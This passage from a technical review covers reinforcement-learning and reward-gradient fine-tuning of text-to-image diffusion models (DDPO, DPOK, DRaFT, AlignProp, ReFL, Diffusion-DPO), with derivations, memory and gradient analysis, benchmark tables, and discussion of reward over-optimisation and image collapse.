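The normalisation in step 3 reduces the noise in the gradient without biasing it, as long as the mean doesn't depend on the image being scored. It also keeps easy prompts from dominating. Suppose pictures of horses average 6.0 on an aesthetic scale and pictures of ants average 4.5. With one overall average of 5.25, an unusually good ant picture scoring 5.0 would count as a failure, and a poor horse picture scoring 5.5 would count as a success. With a separate average for each prompt, the ant picture's normalised score is positive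 and the horse picture's is negative.

A separate average for each prompt is informative only if that prompt comes up often enough. *PRDP* (Deng, 2024) reports that DDPO's version was stable on about 400 prompts, where it outperformed DPOK, but that training became unstable on larger sets. When almost every prompt in a batch is new, the method can only subtract an average over all of them. Deng tested this by removing the per-prompt normalisation from a run with just 45 prompts, and that run was unstable too. GRPO, which researchers applied to flow-matching models in 2025, doesn't need running averages because it generates a group of images for each prompt and compares them with one another.

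Classifier-free guidance caused a different problem. When the team trained only the prediction made with the prompt, image quality fell rapidly after the first round. They suspected that each update left the guidance scale badly matched to the model, so the next round trained on worse images. They fixed the scale at 5.0 and used the guided prediction in training as well as in sampling, so that the Gaussian mean in the likelihood ratio was the one that had produced the images. They demonstrated the effect on a weighting method instead of on DDPO. Training that method with guidance made no difference in the first round but was essential in later ones.

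A run of 50,000 images, or about 195 iterations and 780 updates, took about four hours on a v4-64 TPU pod, a cluster of Google's machine-learning chips. Generating each image takes 50 denoising steps, and training on it takes another 50 with backward passes, while ReFL trains on one step per image. The PyTorch version needs under 10 GB of graphics memory with LoRA, according to the instructions reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry *ddpo-pytorch*. Each of the experiments there took about four hours on eight A100 processors. A single small card can run the same experiments by processing one image at a time, but it takes correspondingly longer.

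### Results against reward-weighted regression

The team compared DDPO with reward-weighted regression (RWR), the weighting approach that Lee and colleagues had used. One version of RWR used exponential weights. The other kept only the best tenth of the images for each prompt, much as RAFT does. The tests used three simple rewards that need no human labels and no judge of whether the picture matches its prompt:

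- compressibility, which favours images that make small JPEG files, with the names of 398 animals as prompts;
- incompressibility, which favours large JPEG files, with the same prompts;
- the LAION aesthetic score, with 45 common animals as prompts.

DDPO reached higher rewards than both versions of RWR on all three reward functions, for the same number of scored images. To make images compress well, the model learned to remove the background and blur what remained. To make them compress badly, it added sharp edges and fine noise, and sometimes extra animals. Under the aesthetic reward, its pictures changed from naturalistic images to stylised line drawings.

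DDPO also had the advantage of training on much fresher images than RWR. It generated 256 at a time, while RWR generated 10,000 and then made 400 updates on them. To separate this advantage from the effect of the objective, the team varied how often RWR generated new images. More frequent generation helped up to a point and then made the results worse, and RWR did not match DDPO at any setting. That is good evidence that the policy gradient itself matters. DDPO uses the exact likelihood of each denoising step, while RWR approximates the likelihood of an image with the diffusion loss.

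The published aesthetic scores are wrong because a bug in the reward code shifted the scale slightly and changed the style of the images. The DDPO team did not repeat the full comparison, but expected the ranking to hold because every method had used the same faulty reward. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* gives a corrected average of 7.4 on a scale from 1 to 10 after 50,000 scored images, a figure the DRaFT team obtained from the DDPO team. Fan and colleagues measured averages of 5.3 to 5.4 for Stable Diffusion v1.5 without fine-tuning on other prompts, so the gain was probably about two points. The DRaFT team reports maximising this score over 200 times faster with gradients.

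In a harder test, the DDPO team rewarded images for matching their prompts, without paying people to judge them. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, described each image. The reward was the description's BERTScore recall, which measures how much of the prompt's meaning the description contains. The prompts combined the 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. Running LLaVA took a lot of computation and occupied a separate machine with eight A100 processors.

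During training, the images came to match their prompts far more often. The average score rose less dramatically, but the team found that even a small rise could accompany a large visible improvement. The original model never succeeded at some prompts, such as a dolphin riding a bike. Training on that prompt alone would probably never have improved it, because no image would have earned a better reward than the rest. The model learned to draw a dolphin riding a bike from its successes with other animals.

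Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons, although the reward did not explicitly favor that style. The team thinks this happened because a bear washing dishes is far more likely to appear in a children's book than in a photograph, so the pretrained model can draw the scene more easily as a cartoon.

Some of the training carried over to new prompts. After aesthetic training on the 45 animals, scores also rose for 38 other animals and, to a lesser extent, for 50 everyday objects such as toasters and chairs. The model trained on activities could draw a capybara washing dishes. It could even draw a parrot driving a car, although both the animal and the activity were new. These tests were narrow, using short prompts of one type, and did not include a human comparison with the original model's images, as the ReFL tests had.

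### Noise and misspelled numbers

Two of the experiments ended in over-optimisation. When training for incompressibility went on long enough, the animals disappeared from the images and the model produced only high-frequency noise, which earned a high reward because it is very hard to compress.

The other case involved counting. The team gave the model prompts for a certain number of animals and used LLaVA to judge the results. Stable Diffusion has difficulty drawing the right number. It learned to write the number in the picture instead, because LLaVA scored those images higher. One image had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Researchers call this a typographic attack, since text in an image overrides what the image shows. In this case the attack arose during training without anyone designing it.

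LLaVA's weakness would have been hard to spot from the reward alone, because the reward rose as expected. The DDPO team knew of no general method for preventing over-optimisation, so they looked at saved versions of each model and chose the last one before the images began to deteriorate. This works in a short experiment, but it depends on a person noticing the fault and gives up any progress that further training might have made.

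### DPOK's penalty on every step

Fan and colleagues chose to restrain the model during training, using the KL term of the standard objective. That term depends on the intractable likelihood of finished images, so DPOK replaces it with an upper bound:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0 \mid c)\big) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{x_t \sim p_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\big)\Big]$$

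The proof has two steps. First, the divergence between finished images is at most the divergence between whole trajectories, because a trajectory includes its finished image and looking at only part of the data can never make two distributions easier to tell apart. Second, the trajectory divergence equals the sum on the right, because the logarithm of a trajectory's probability is a sum over steps and both models start from the same noise distribution.

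Every term of that sum is easy to compute. DPOK keeps the width of each Gaussian fixed and trains only its mean, so the divergence for one step is

$$\frac{\lVert \mu_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2}{2 s_t^2}$$

If the old mean of 0.80 in the worked example came from the reference model, moving it to 0.81 adds a penalty of $0.01^2 / (2 \times 0.01) = 0.005$. The bound can be loose. If two models produce the same images through different intermediate steps, the divergence between their finished images is zero, but the penalty still includes every difference between those steps.

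DPOK maximises $\alpha$ times the expected reward minus $\beta$ times this sum. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ was 10 and $\beta$ was 0.01, so a gain of one point of ImageReward offsets 1,000 units of divergence. A 50-step run contains 819,200 latent numbers, so 1,000 units spread evenly over them let each mean move by only about 5% of its noise width.

The gradient that DPOK follows is incomplete. Write $\mathrm{KL}_t$ for the divergence at step $t$. Since the weights affect both the size of each divergence and which noisy latents the sampler visits, the exact gradient of the penalty has two parts:

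$$\sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL}_t\big] \;+\; \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}_t \sum_{t' > t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t'-1} \mid x_{t'}, c)\Big]$$

Steps with $t' > t$ come earlier in sampling, because $t$ counts down. The second part would make an early action less likely if it led to a latent where the two models differ greatly. Fan and colleagues leave it out because it takes more computation, and they report that the first part works well alone. The penalty therefore discourages the model from departing from the reference at the latents it visits, but not from moving towards latents where it will depart further.

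### What DPOK achieved

Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 with LoRA, using ImageReward as the reward. They trained a separate model for each of four prompts, which tested colour ("A green colored rabbit"), composition ("A cat and a dog"), counting ("Four wolves in the park") and location ("A dog on the moon"). On similarly simple prompts, they found that ImageReward agreed with people's choices in 86% of comparisons for colour, about 80% for location and composition, and 74% for counting. It had agreed with people 65% of the time on real users' prompts.

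The DPOK paper compares its method with supervised fine-tuning in the style of Lee and colleagues, using a KL penalty in both. Both trained on 20,000 images, but the supervised model used a fixed set from the original model while DPOK kept generating new ones. DPOK's images had higher ImageReward and aesthetic scores, and the supervised model's images were often over-saturated. Eight people compared sets of images from the two models without knowing which was which, and on average they preferred DPOK's for both quality and match to the prompt.

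A fifth prompt, "Four roses", is also the name of a whiskey, and the original model tended to draw bottles. After training, it drew flowers, and the average ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

To train on many prompts at once, DPOK adds a value function, a second network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished latent, and subtracts the prediction from the actual reward. This serves the same purpose as DDPO's per-prompt averages but can also account for how a particular picture is turning out. The value function raised the final ImageReward score from 0.86 to 1.51 even with the single prompt about a dog on the moon. The runs with many prompts used 50,000 images and a KL weight one tenth as large.

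| Prompts | ImageReward before | ImageReward after | Aesthetic score before | Aesthetic score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 from MS-COCO | 0.22 | 0.55 | 5.39 | 5.43 |
| 183 from DrawBench | 0.13 | 0.58 | 5.31 | 5.35 |

The gain of 0.45 on DrawBench, a collection of difficult test prompts, is close to the 0.50 that ReFL gained on real users' prompts. But Fan and colleagues tested on the prompts they had trained on, whereas Xu and colleagues used held-out prompts. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that training on many prompts took longer and needed more tuning and engineering.

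### Disagreement over the KL penalty

Fan and colleagues tested the penalty by training on the green rabbit with and without it. Without it, some images had over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. With it, the model scored well on both ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. The penalty was less useful in supervised training, where it improved the aesthetic score but generally lowered ImageReward. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that DPOK applies the penalty to the images the model is currently producing, while supervised training applies it only to the fixed set.

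The DDPO team was less convinced that a KL penalty helped. They cited language-model research by Leo Gao and colleagues, who had found that the penalty might have no more effect than stopping training early. When the team ran DDPO without a penalty on DPOK's four prompts, it scored higher than DPOK, but on one prompt the model showed signs of over-optimisation within 25,000 scored images.

The higher scores do not settle whether the KL penalty is worthwhile. The penalty gives up some reward to preserve other qualities, so a method without one should score higher on the reward it trains on. Neither group had people compare images from the two methods at the same ImageReward score, which would be the useful test. Fan and colleagues' evidence for the penalty in reinforcement learning comes from one prompt and 50 images per model. The failure on one of the four prompts still supports their concern,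 since it appeared after only slightly more images than DPOK's own runs used.

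## September and October 2023: DRaFT and AlignProp backpropagate through the sampling chain

In September 2023, four researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning), which differentiates the reward through the whole denoising trajectory, an approach the DPOK team had considered and decided against. In October, *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) presented a similar method, AlignProp. Both methods run the full sampler, score the finished image, and send the reward gradient back through the denoising steps to the network's weights. ReFL scores an estimate of the finished image and sends the gradient back through only one step.

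Fan and Lee (2023) had raised this objection before DPOK, in January's *Optimizing DDPM Sampling with Shortcut Fine-Tuning*. They warned that differentiating through many denoising steps uses a lot of memory, and that the gradient may vanish or explode. Recurrent neural networks have the same trouble because they also apply one set of weights repeatedly. On toy datasets, Fan and Lee's policy gradient did at least as well as the direct gradient. The memory problem had a standard solution, but the unstable gradients were harder to deal with, and the DRaFT and AlignProp teams handled them differently.

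### Fitting 50 steps into memory

A backward pass needs the activations of every network call it goes through. Prabhudesai and colleagues give these figures for Stable Diffusion, beginning with the figure for ordinary training on one image at a time.

| Set-up | Graphics memory |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one denoising step | about 20 GB |
| Backpropagation through 50 steps | about 1 TB |
| 50 steps, training only LoRA weights | about 500 GB |
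| 50 steps, with LoRA and gradient checkpointing | 15 GB |

The terabyte figure is 50 times 20 GB. It probably overstates the need, because the activations grow with the number of steps but the weights and the optimiser's state do not. The actual requirement would still have been far more than one graphics processor held in 2023.

LoRA reduced the number of trained parameters from 800 million to 800,000, but most of the memory saving came from gradient checkpointing.

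1. Run the sampler from noise to image, storing only the latent that enters each step.
2. Score the image and compute the reward gradient.
3. Take the last denoising step, run the network on its stored latent again, and this time keep the activations.
4. Backpropagate through that step, add its contribution to the total, and free the activations.
5. Repeat for the step before it, until the backward pass reaches the starting noise.

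At any moment, memory holds the activations of one network call plus 50 latents. Each latent has 16,384 numbers, so all 50 take only a few megabytes. Checkpointing requires a second forward call for every sampling step, and Prabhudesai and colleagues put the total at about twice the processing per training step. They also tried EDICT, a sampler built from invertible layers, which can reconstruct earlier states instead of storing them. It was half as fast as checkpointing and reached a lower reward.

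### Gradients that grow along the chain

DRaFT maximises the expected reward of the finished image. It needs no likelihood, so it can use the deterministic DDIM sampler, which DDPO cannot use. With DDIM, the image is a differentiable function of the starting noise, the prompt and the weights. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* reports similar results with a sampler that adds fresh noise, which the backward pass can treat as a constant.

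Let $v_0 = \partial r/\partial x_0$ be the reward gradient at the finished latent. The chain rule carries it back one step at a time and collects a contribution to the weights at each step:

$$v_t = \left(\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top} v_{t-1}, \qquad \nabla_\theta\, r = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} v_{t-1}$$

In the second formula, the derivative with respect to $\theta$ holds $x_t$ fixed. The early denoising steps have large $t$, so their contributions to the gradient include many factors $\partial x_{t-1}/\partial x_t$. If these factors tend to enlarge the vectors they multiply, the contributions explode.

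A toy chain with one number per latent and one weight shows how fast this happens. Let every step be

$$x_{t-1} = 1.1\,x_t + \theta$$

A small change in $\theta$ at the last step changes $x_0$ by the same amount. The same change one step earlier counts 1.1 times as much, then 1.21 times, and so on. Differentiating through the last $K$ steps gives

$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta} = 1 + 1.1 + \cdots + 1.1^{K-1} = \frac{1.1^K - 1}{0.1}$$

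which is 1 for $K = 1$, about 16 for $K = 10$ and about 1,164 for $K = 50$. The first of the 50 steps alone contributes 107. With 0.9 in place of 1.1, the total for $K = 50$ is only about 10 and the first step contributes 0.006, which is the vanishing case.

Stable Diffusion's gradients explode during backpropagation through the sampling chain, and the DRaFT team found that their norm grew with the number of steps in the backward pass. *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2024) later reported that the norm climbed rapidly from about 15 steps, and *You Only Look One Step* (Dou, Li and colleagues, 2025) also reported a sharp rise.

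The usual remedy is gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set limit. The DRaFT team tried limits from 0.001 to 1,000. When training through all 50 steps, the strictest limit helped a lot and the loosest hindered training, but even with clipping, the results were worse than with shorter backward passes. Clipping shortens the whole gradient without changing its direction, so if the early steps dominate the sum before clipping, they still dominate it afterwards.

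### DRaFT-K and DRaFT-LV

To shorten the backward pass, DRaFT-$K$ runs all 50 sampling steps but differentiates only through the last $K$, keeping the terms from $t = 1$ to $t = K$ in the sum above. With $K = 1$, the backward pass goes through the network once and needs no checkpointing.

This makes the gradient biased. *Reward Score Matching* (2026), which puts many reward-based methods into one framework, classes full DRaFT as an unbiased estimator that needs a prohibitive amount of memory at scale. DRaFT-$K$ gives up unbiasedness to use less memory, and its update contains no reward signal from any step before the last $K$. The bias is large. The DRaFT team found that the one-step gradient was nearly at right angles to gradients computed through more than 30 steps. Training can still work. To first order, a small step along the truncated gradient changes the reward in proportion to the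 lengths of the truncated and full gradients and the cosine of the angle between them, so the reward rises even if that angle is only slightly below 90 degrees.

DRaFT-LV (low variance) gets more out of each generated image. Generating it takes 50 denoising steps, after which DRaFT-1 uses it for a single gradient. DRaFT-LV reuses it:

1. Generate an image and compute the DRaFT-1 gradient.
2. Add fresh noise to the finished latent, at the low level of the last denoising step: $x_1 = \alpha_1 x_0 + \sigma_1 \epsilon$.
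3. Denoise once, score the result, and add its gradient to the total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new noise, $n$ times in all.

With $n = 2$, this added around 10% to the computation and made training about twice as efficient as DRaFT-1. The team also tried to avoid the extra reward evaluations by computing the reward gradient once and reusing it for every noisy copy. That version was unstable and did not learn effectively, perhaps because the reward gradient differs too much between copies.

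### ReFL as a special case

A stop-gradient lets a value through in the forward pass and blocks the gradient in the backward pass. The DRaFT paper presents one algorithm in which the methods differ mainly in where they place the stop-gradient. AlignProp, which came a month later, fits the same scheme.

| Method | Steps that receive a gradient | What the reward model scores |
|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | All 50 | The finished image |
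| DRaFT-$K$ | The last $K$ | The finished image |
| DRaFT-LV | The last one, repeated with fresh noise | The finished image and its re-noised, denoised copies |
| ReFL | One step, chosen at random near the end | The one-step estimate made there |
| AlignProp | The last $K$, with $K$ drawn at random for each update | The finished image |

If ReFL's random choice covers only the last step, its one-step estimate is the finished image and the method is the same as DRaFT-1.

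The DRaFT paper's pseudocode defines $g$ as the gradient of the reward and then updates the weights with $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This update lowers the reward, but DRaFT maximises it, so the minus sign should be a plus.

### DRaFT's results

DRaFT fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 with LoRA, using a guidance scale of 7.5 in both training and sampling. To optimize the LAION aesthetic score, it trained on DDPO's 45 animal prompts for 2,000 updates of four images each, which took about an hour and a half on four Google TPUv4 chips. The paper reports a speed-up of more than 200 times over DDPO. If that refers to scored images, DRaFT needed fewer than 250 of them to match the result DDPO reached after 50,000.

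For human preferences, they trained on HPSv2 for 10,000 updates of 16 images each, which took about eight hours on 16 chips. The test prompts asked for animation, concept art, paintings and photographs.

| Model | Average HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 0.2695 |
| ReFL | 0.3427 |
| DRaFT-50 (full chain) | 0.3033 |
| DRaFT-30 | 0.3116 |
| DRaFT-10 | 0.3431 |
| DRaFT-5 | 0.3500 |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.3467 |
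| DRaFT-LV | 0.3536 |
| DRaFT-1 trained on PickScore | 0.2875 |

Differentiating through the full chain (DRaFT-50) gave less than half the gain of differentiating through one step (DRaFT-1), although every variant made the same number of updates and the full-chain updates took far more computation. DRaFT-5 scored slightly higher than DRaFT-1, but the team judged that DRaFT-1 gave the most improvement for the computation used. The team also trained a second network to predict the final reward from unfinished latents, and used that network's gradient at every step. This approach also trains the early steps, and it beat DRaFT-50 but not the truncated versions. The poor result for DRaFT-50 therefore probably comes from the long backward pass rather than from training the early steps.

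The scores overstate how much the pictures improved, because all the models but the last were trained on HPSv2. Training DRaFT-1 on PickScore, which is also based on human choices, raised the HPSv2 score by 0.018, less than a quarter of the gain from training on HPSv2 directly. Much of the gain from training on HPSv2 is therefore specific to that scorer. Changing the prompts mattered less. A model trained on HPSv2 with prompts from Pick-a-Pic scored 0.3332, which preserved about four fifths of the full gain.

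The DRaFT paper also reports that adding guidance to ReFL's training, which normally omits it, gave about the same result, possibly because fine-tuning makes up for the missing guidance.

In a longer run, the team combined PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score. The model drew more detailed and stylised pictures, and it almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", while the original model did so less than half the time. But it also added detail when a prompt asked for a simple drawing.

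Some non-differentiable rewards have close differentiable substitutes. DDPO had trained on JPEG file size, which has no derivative. The DRaFT team rewrote JPEG compression in differentiable form and rewarded images that changed little when compressed and restored, which again produced plain backgrounds and simple shapes. Using an object detector as the reward, they trained the model to leave people out of pictures of a farmers' market and to add strawberries to bowls of fruit. Using a classifier of unsafe content, they trained it to respond to "swimsuit" with the garment laid flat instead of people wearing one.

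### What last-step training changes

The last denoising step can alter only fine detail. DRaFT-1 trains through that step alone, but it can still change an image's content because its LoRA weights are applied throughout sampling. DRaFT tested the effect of this on models trained through the last few steps, using the LoRA weights for only part of the sampling run. Turning the weights on only near the end barely changed the images. They had to be active for at least 10 to 20 of the 50 steps to make a substantial difference. Turning them on at the start and off later showed that the early steps were also important.

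Because the steps share the same weights, an update that makes the last prediction more colourful also shifts the earlier predictions, and these shifts add up over a whole run. Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off AlignProp's LoRA weights in blocks of ten steps and found that the early steps mostly affected the content of the image, while the late steps mostly affected its fine detail.

This carry-over has limits. Wu and colleagues rewarded images for symmetry, measured by how much each image differed from its mirror image. Symmetry depends on overall layout, which takes shape early in sampling, and ReFL and DRaFT-LV failed to learn it. Wu and colleagues' own method, which trains steps spread over the whole run, reduced the error from above 0.7 to 0.055. A style can evidently carry over from the last step to the others, but layout may need a direct training signal in the early steps.

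### Why last-step training failed for the ReFL team

DRaFT-1 trains only the last step, which Xu and colleagues had tried and rejected as unstable when they designed ReFL. Xu and colleagues updated the whole denoising network in half precision, at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, and mixed in a pretraining loss. The DRaFT team trained small LoRA matrices in full precision at a rate 20 to 40 times higher. They also used weight decay, which pulls the LoRA matrices towards zero and so the model towards the original. Clipping doesn't explain the difference in stability, because DRaFT-1 performed almost identically with every clipping limit from 0.001 to 1,000. Numerical precision might explain it, because the gradient at the last step carries the small factor $\sigma_t/\alpha_t$, and half precision rounds very small numbers badly. Nobody has changed these settings one at a time, so the cause remains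 unknown.

Choosing the step at random, as ReFL does, brought no advantage under the DRaFT team's settings. ReFL scored 0.3427 and DRaFT-1 scored 0.3467. But Dou and colleagues later saw some of the problems that Xu and colleagues had described, even with LoRA. They trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on the 45 animals for 1,000 updates, at the learning rate the DRaFT team had used for these prompts and with larger batches. Training only the last step worked at first, then became unstable and damaged the content of the images, which they attribute to poor generalisation to the earlier steps. Last-step training can work, but it is less dependable in long runs than DRaFT's results alone suggest.

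### AlignProp's random truncation

Prabhudesai and colleagues also began by backpropagating through the full chain, but within two training epochs the model produced the same image for every prompt. AlignProp therefore draws $K$ uniformly at random between 0 and 50 for each update. The researchers avoided a fixed cut-off like DRaFT-$K$'s because it would favour the late steps and might leave the image's content unchanged.

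They based this on *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time* (Tallec and Ollivier, 2017), which studied truncation in recurrent networks and showed how bad its bias can be. In one example, a parameter has a helpful short-term effect but a larger harmful effect later. Truncated training got the sign of the gradient wrong and diverged, even when it backpropagated through 100 steps in a system where signals took 23 steps to arrive.

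However, Tallec and Ollivier state that random truncation lengths do not remove the bias by themselves, because long-range contributions are still included in the gradient less often than short-range ones. To correct this, they divide each contribution by the probability that it is included. AlignProp's published update has no such correction. The last denoising step receives a gradient in almost every update, the step halfway along the chain in about half of them, and the first step in about one in 50.

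AlignProp therefore still gives the late steps more weight, though the weighting is less abrupt than in DRaFT-$K$. In the toy chain, averaging the gradient over all values of $K$ from 1 to 50 gives 246, compared with 1,164 for the full chain. Tallec and Ollivier's correction would raise the average to the full chain's value, and the gradient would explode again. The lack of this correction may be one reason AlignProp works where full backpropagation collapsed.

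The AlignProp paper compares its method with reward-weighted regression and DDPO on Stable Diffusion v1.5, after 100 epochs of training. It reports HPSv2 scores about ten times larger than DRaFT's, so the table divides AlignProp's scores by ten.

| Method | Aesthetic score, training animals | Aesthetic score, new animals | HPSv2, training prompts | HPSv2, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.73 | 5.64 | 0.274 | 0.286 |
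| Reward-weighted regression | 6.21 | 6.04 | 0.281 | 0.291 |
| DDPO | 7.18 | 6.82 | 0.287 | 0.293 |
| AlignProp | 8.94 | 8.71 | 0.330 | 0.332 |

AlignProp needed one twenty-fifth as much data as DDPO. On four A100 processors, it reached an HPSv2 score of 0.28 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. This speedup is a more conservative figure than DRaFT's factor of 200, and it measures time, which matters more to users than the number of scored images.

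The team also asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to compare pairs of images from models trained on HPSv2. Workers answered two questions, which image had better quality and which was more consistent with the text, and each question received 500 responses.

| AlignProp against | Chose AlignProp for quality | Chose AlignProp for match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 65.6% |
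| ReFL | 71.2% | 65.0% |
| DDPO | 82.4% | 63.6% |

With 500 responses, the standard error is about two percentage points, so these margins are too large to be due to chance. They are the best evidence from either team that reward gradients produced images people liked better, and not just higher scores. But Prabhudesai and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, and the comparison did not include DRaFT.

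### Short or long backward passes

The two teams reached opposite conclusions about $K$. The AlignProp team tested fixed values on HPSv2 and got 0.291 with $K = 1$, 0.314 with $K = 10$ and 0.330 with their random $K$. The DRaFT team found that scores fell as $K$ rose above 5. AlignProp's score with $K = 1$ is barely above the untrained model's, while DRaFT-1 reached 0.347 on its own test prompts. Something other than $K$ must have limited AlignProp's one-step version. Its learning rate was five times higher than the one DRaFT used for HPSv2, and the number of updates may have differed too.

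In 2024, Wu and colleagues compared the methods by training each for two hours on four A100 GPUs, with the same base model, learning rate and LoRA size, and testing on 400 prompts. They included two versions of ReFL, one choosing the trained step from the last 10 steps and the other from the last 20.

| Method | HPS v2.1 | PickScore | Aesthetic score | Symmetry error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
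| ReFL, last 10 | 39.18 | 0.2488 | 9.585 | 0.7512 |
| ReFL, last 20 | 39.43 | 0.2491 | 9.911 | 0.7328 |
| DRaFT-LV | 39.02 | 0.2477 | 9.615 | 0.7648 |
| DRaFT-10 | 37.62 | 0.2456 | 8.317 | 0.7250 |
| AlignProp | 34.04 | 0.2297 | 6.627 | 0.7840 |

For a fixed amount of computation, short backward passes give clearly better results on all three preference scores. AlignProp came last because each update takes so long that it completes far fewer. It did not learn symmetry either, even though it trains the early steps. The shared learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ may also have hurt it, since this is a fiftieth of the rate Prabhudesai and colleagues used.

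ReFL did surprisingly well, given DRaFT-LV's reported twofold advantage over it. ReFL stops sampling at the step it trains, which saves time on every image, and a comparison by hours reflects that saving. *ImageReFL*, from 2025, still describes ReFL as among the most effective methods of this kind.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether exploding gradients caused the trouble with long chains. They blocked the gradient at the network's input, so that it could travel back only through the part of the sampling formula that copies the latent forward. This stopped the gradient norm from exploding. Full-chain DRaFT then learned, although it had failed to train at all in their set-up before. AlignProp needed about half as many iterations to reach a similar reward.

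Research on recurrent networks gives little guidance on how many steps to backpropagate through. *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias* (Aicher, Foti and Fox, 2019) presents a method for choosing the number that keeps the bias within a set limit, but the method relies on gradient contributions from distant steps shrinking geometrically, and in Stable Diffusion they grow.

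The evidence favours a small $K$ when the budget is limited and the reward mainly concerns style or general appeal. In the experiment by Dou and colleagues, AlignProp's random $K$ avoided the instability of last-step training, an advantage that equal-time scores don't show, but it took about twice as long as their own method.

### Collapse and attempts to prevent it

DRaFT's images improved at first, but with continued training on the aesthetic score the model produced nearly the same high-scoring picture every time. This happens because DRaFT and AlignProp maximise the reward without a KL penalty, so the optimal model generates only the highest-scoring image for each prompt. The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, so the same image can score highest for every prompt, and a faster training method reaches that point sooner.

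Other rewards caused different faults. When the reward was CLIP similarity, scores rose while image quality fell. When the reward favored images that compress badly, training too long produced harsh textures and an octopus with more than eight arms.

The DRaFT team tried two ways of keeping the images varied, and neither worked:

- They applied dropout to the aesthetic predictor, which switches off a random part of the network at each evaluation so that the generator cannot exploit fixed quirks. The images collapsed even with 95% of it switched off.
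- They added a reward for differences between images in the same batch, measured either by pixel distance or by LPIPS, a network-based measure of how different two images look. With a large weight on LPIPS, the images varied more but had lower aesthetic scores and an exaggerated style.

They had more success with limiting how much training changed the model. They compared three methods for doing this, training on HPSv2 and using PickScore as a check because they assumed a real improvement should raise both scores.

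- **Early stopping** uses a version of the model saved before the end of training.
- **KL regularisation** adds the penalty $\beta\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta - \epsilon_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2$, the squared difference between the noise predictions of the trained and the reference model.
- **LoRA scaling** trains without restraint and afterwards multiplies the LoRA update by a number below 1, so that each layer computes with $W_0 + \alpha BA$. With $\alpha = 0$ the model is the original, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is the fully trained one.

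LoRA scaling gave the best PickScore for a given HPSv2 score. It is also the most convenient method, because the user can adjust $\alpha$ after a single training run, while each KL weight needs its own run. The team set $\alpha$ to 0.75 for the model trained on three rewards. Dou and colleagues later confirmed that scaling down the LoRA weights restores some of the lost variety.

The test is weaker evidence against KL penalties than it appears, because DRaFT computed the penalty only at the last denoising step, whereas DPOK applies it at every step. PickScore is also an imperfect check on HPSv2, since both were fine-tuned from the same CLIP model and may share its errors. Adjoint Matching, a later reward-gradient method, returned to the KL-penalised objective.

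LoRA weights trained on different rewards can also be combined. Prabhudesai and colleagues averaged the weights of a model trained for aesthetics and one trained for compressibility. The aesthetics model scored 7.13 for aesthetics, and the compressibility model scored 8.32 for compressibility. The averaged model scored 6.61 and 7.92, keeping most of both gains without further training. To limit over-optimisation, they stopped training early, at the seventh epoch for the aesthetic reward.

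Collapse has remained a problem for these methods. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) uses DRaFT-1 and DDPO as baselines, and its sample images for them come from the last checkpoint before each model collapsed. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) treats reward hacking as an open weakness of training on reward scores and tests its remedy on DRaFT-LV and AlignProp, among others.

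## November 2023: Diffusion-DPO and D3PO learn from preference pairs without a reward model

When ReFL, DDPO or DRaFT trains a generator on human preferences, it uses a reward model, and the generator can learn to exploit that model's errors. In November 2023, two groups introduced methods that train directly on preference pairs instead. Bram Wallace and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) introduced D3PO (direct preference for denoising diffusion policy optimization) in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*. Both methods adapt direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues had published for language models in May 2023.

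The two methods have nearly the same loss but train on different data. Diffusion-DPO takes finished images from a fixed dataset and adds noise to them. D3PO generates new images, stores every intermediate latent, and needs people to label the results during training.

### The DPO loss for language models

DPO starts from the closed-form optimum of the KL-penalised objective, which multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Solving that formula for the reward gives

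$$r(c, x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

If we know the ideal aligned model, we can read off the reward it is ideal for. The same formula assigns a reward to any other model $p_\theta$, based on how much more probable it makes each answer than the reference model does. DPO puts this implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry model. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the unknown $\beta \log Z(c)$ cancels, and the loss is

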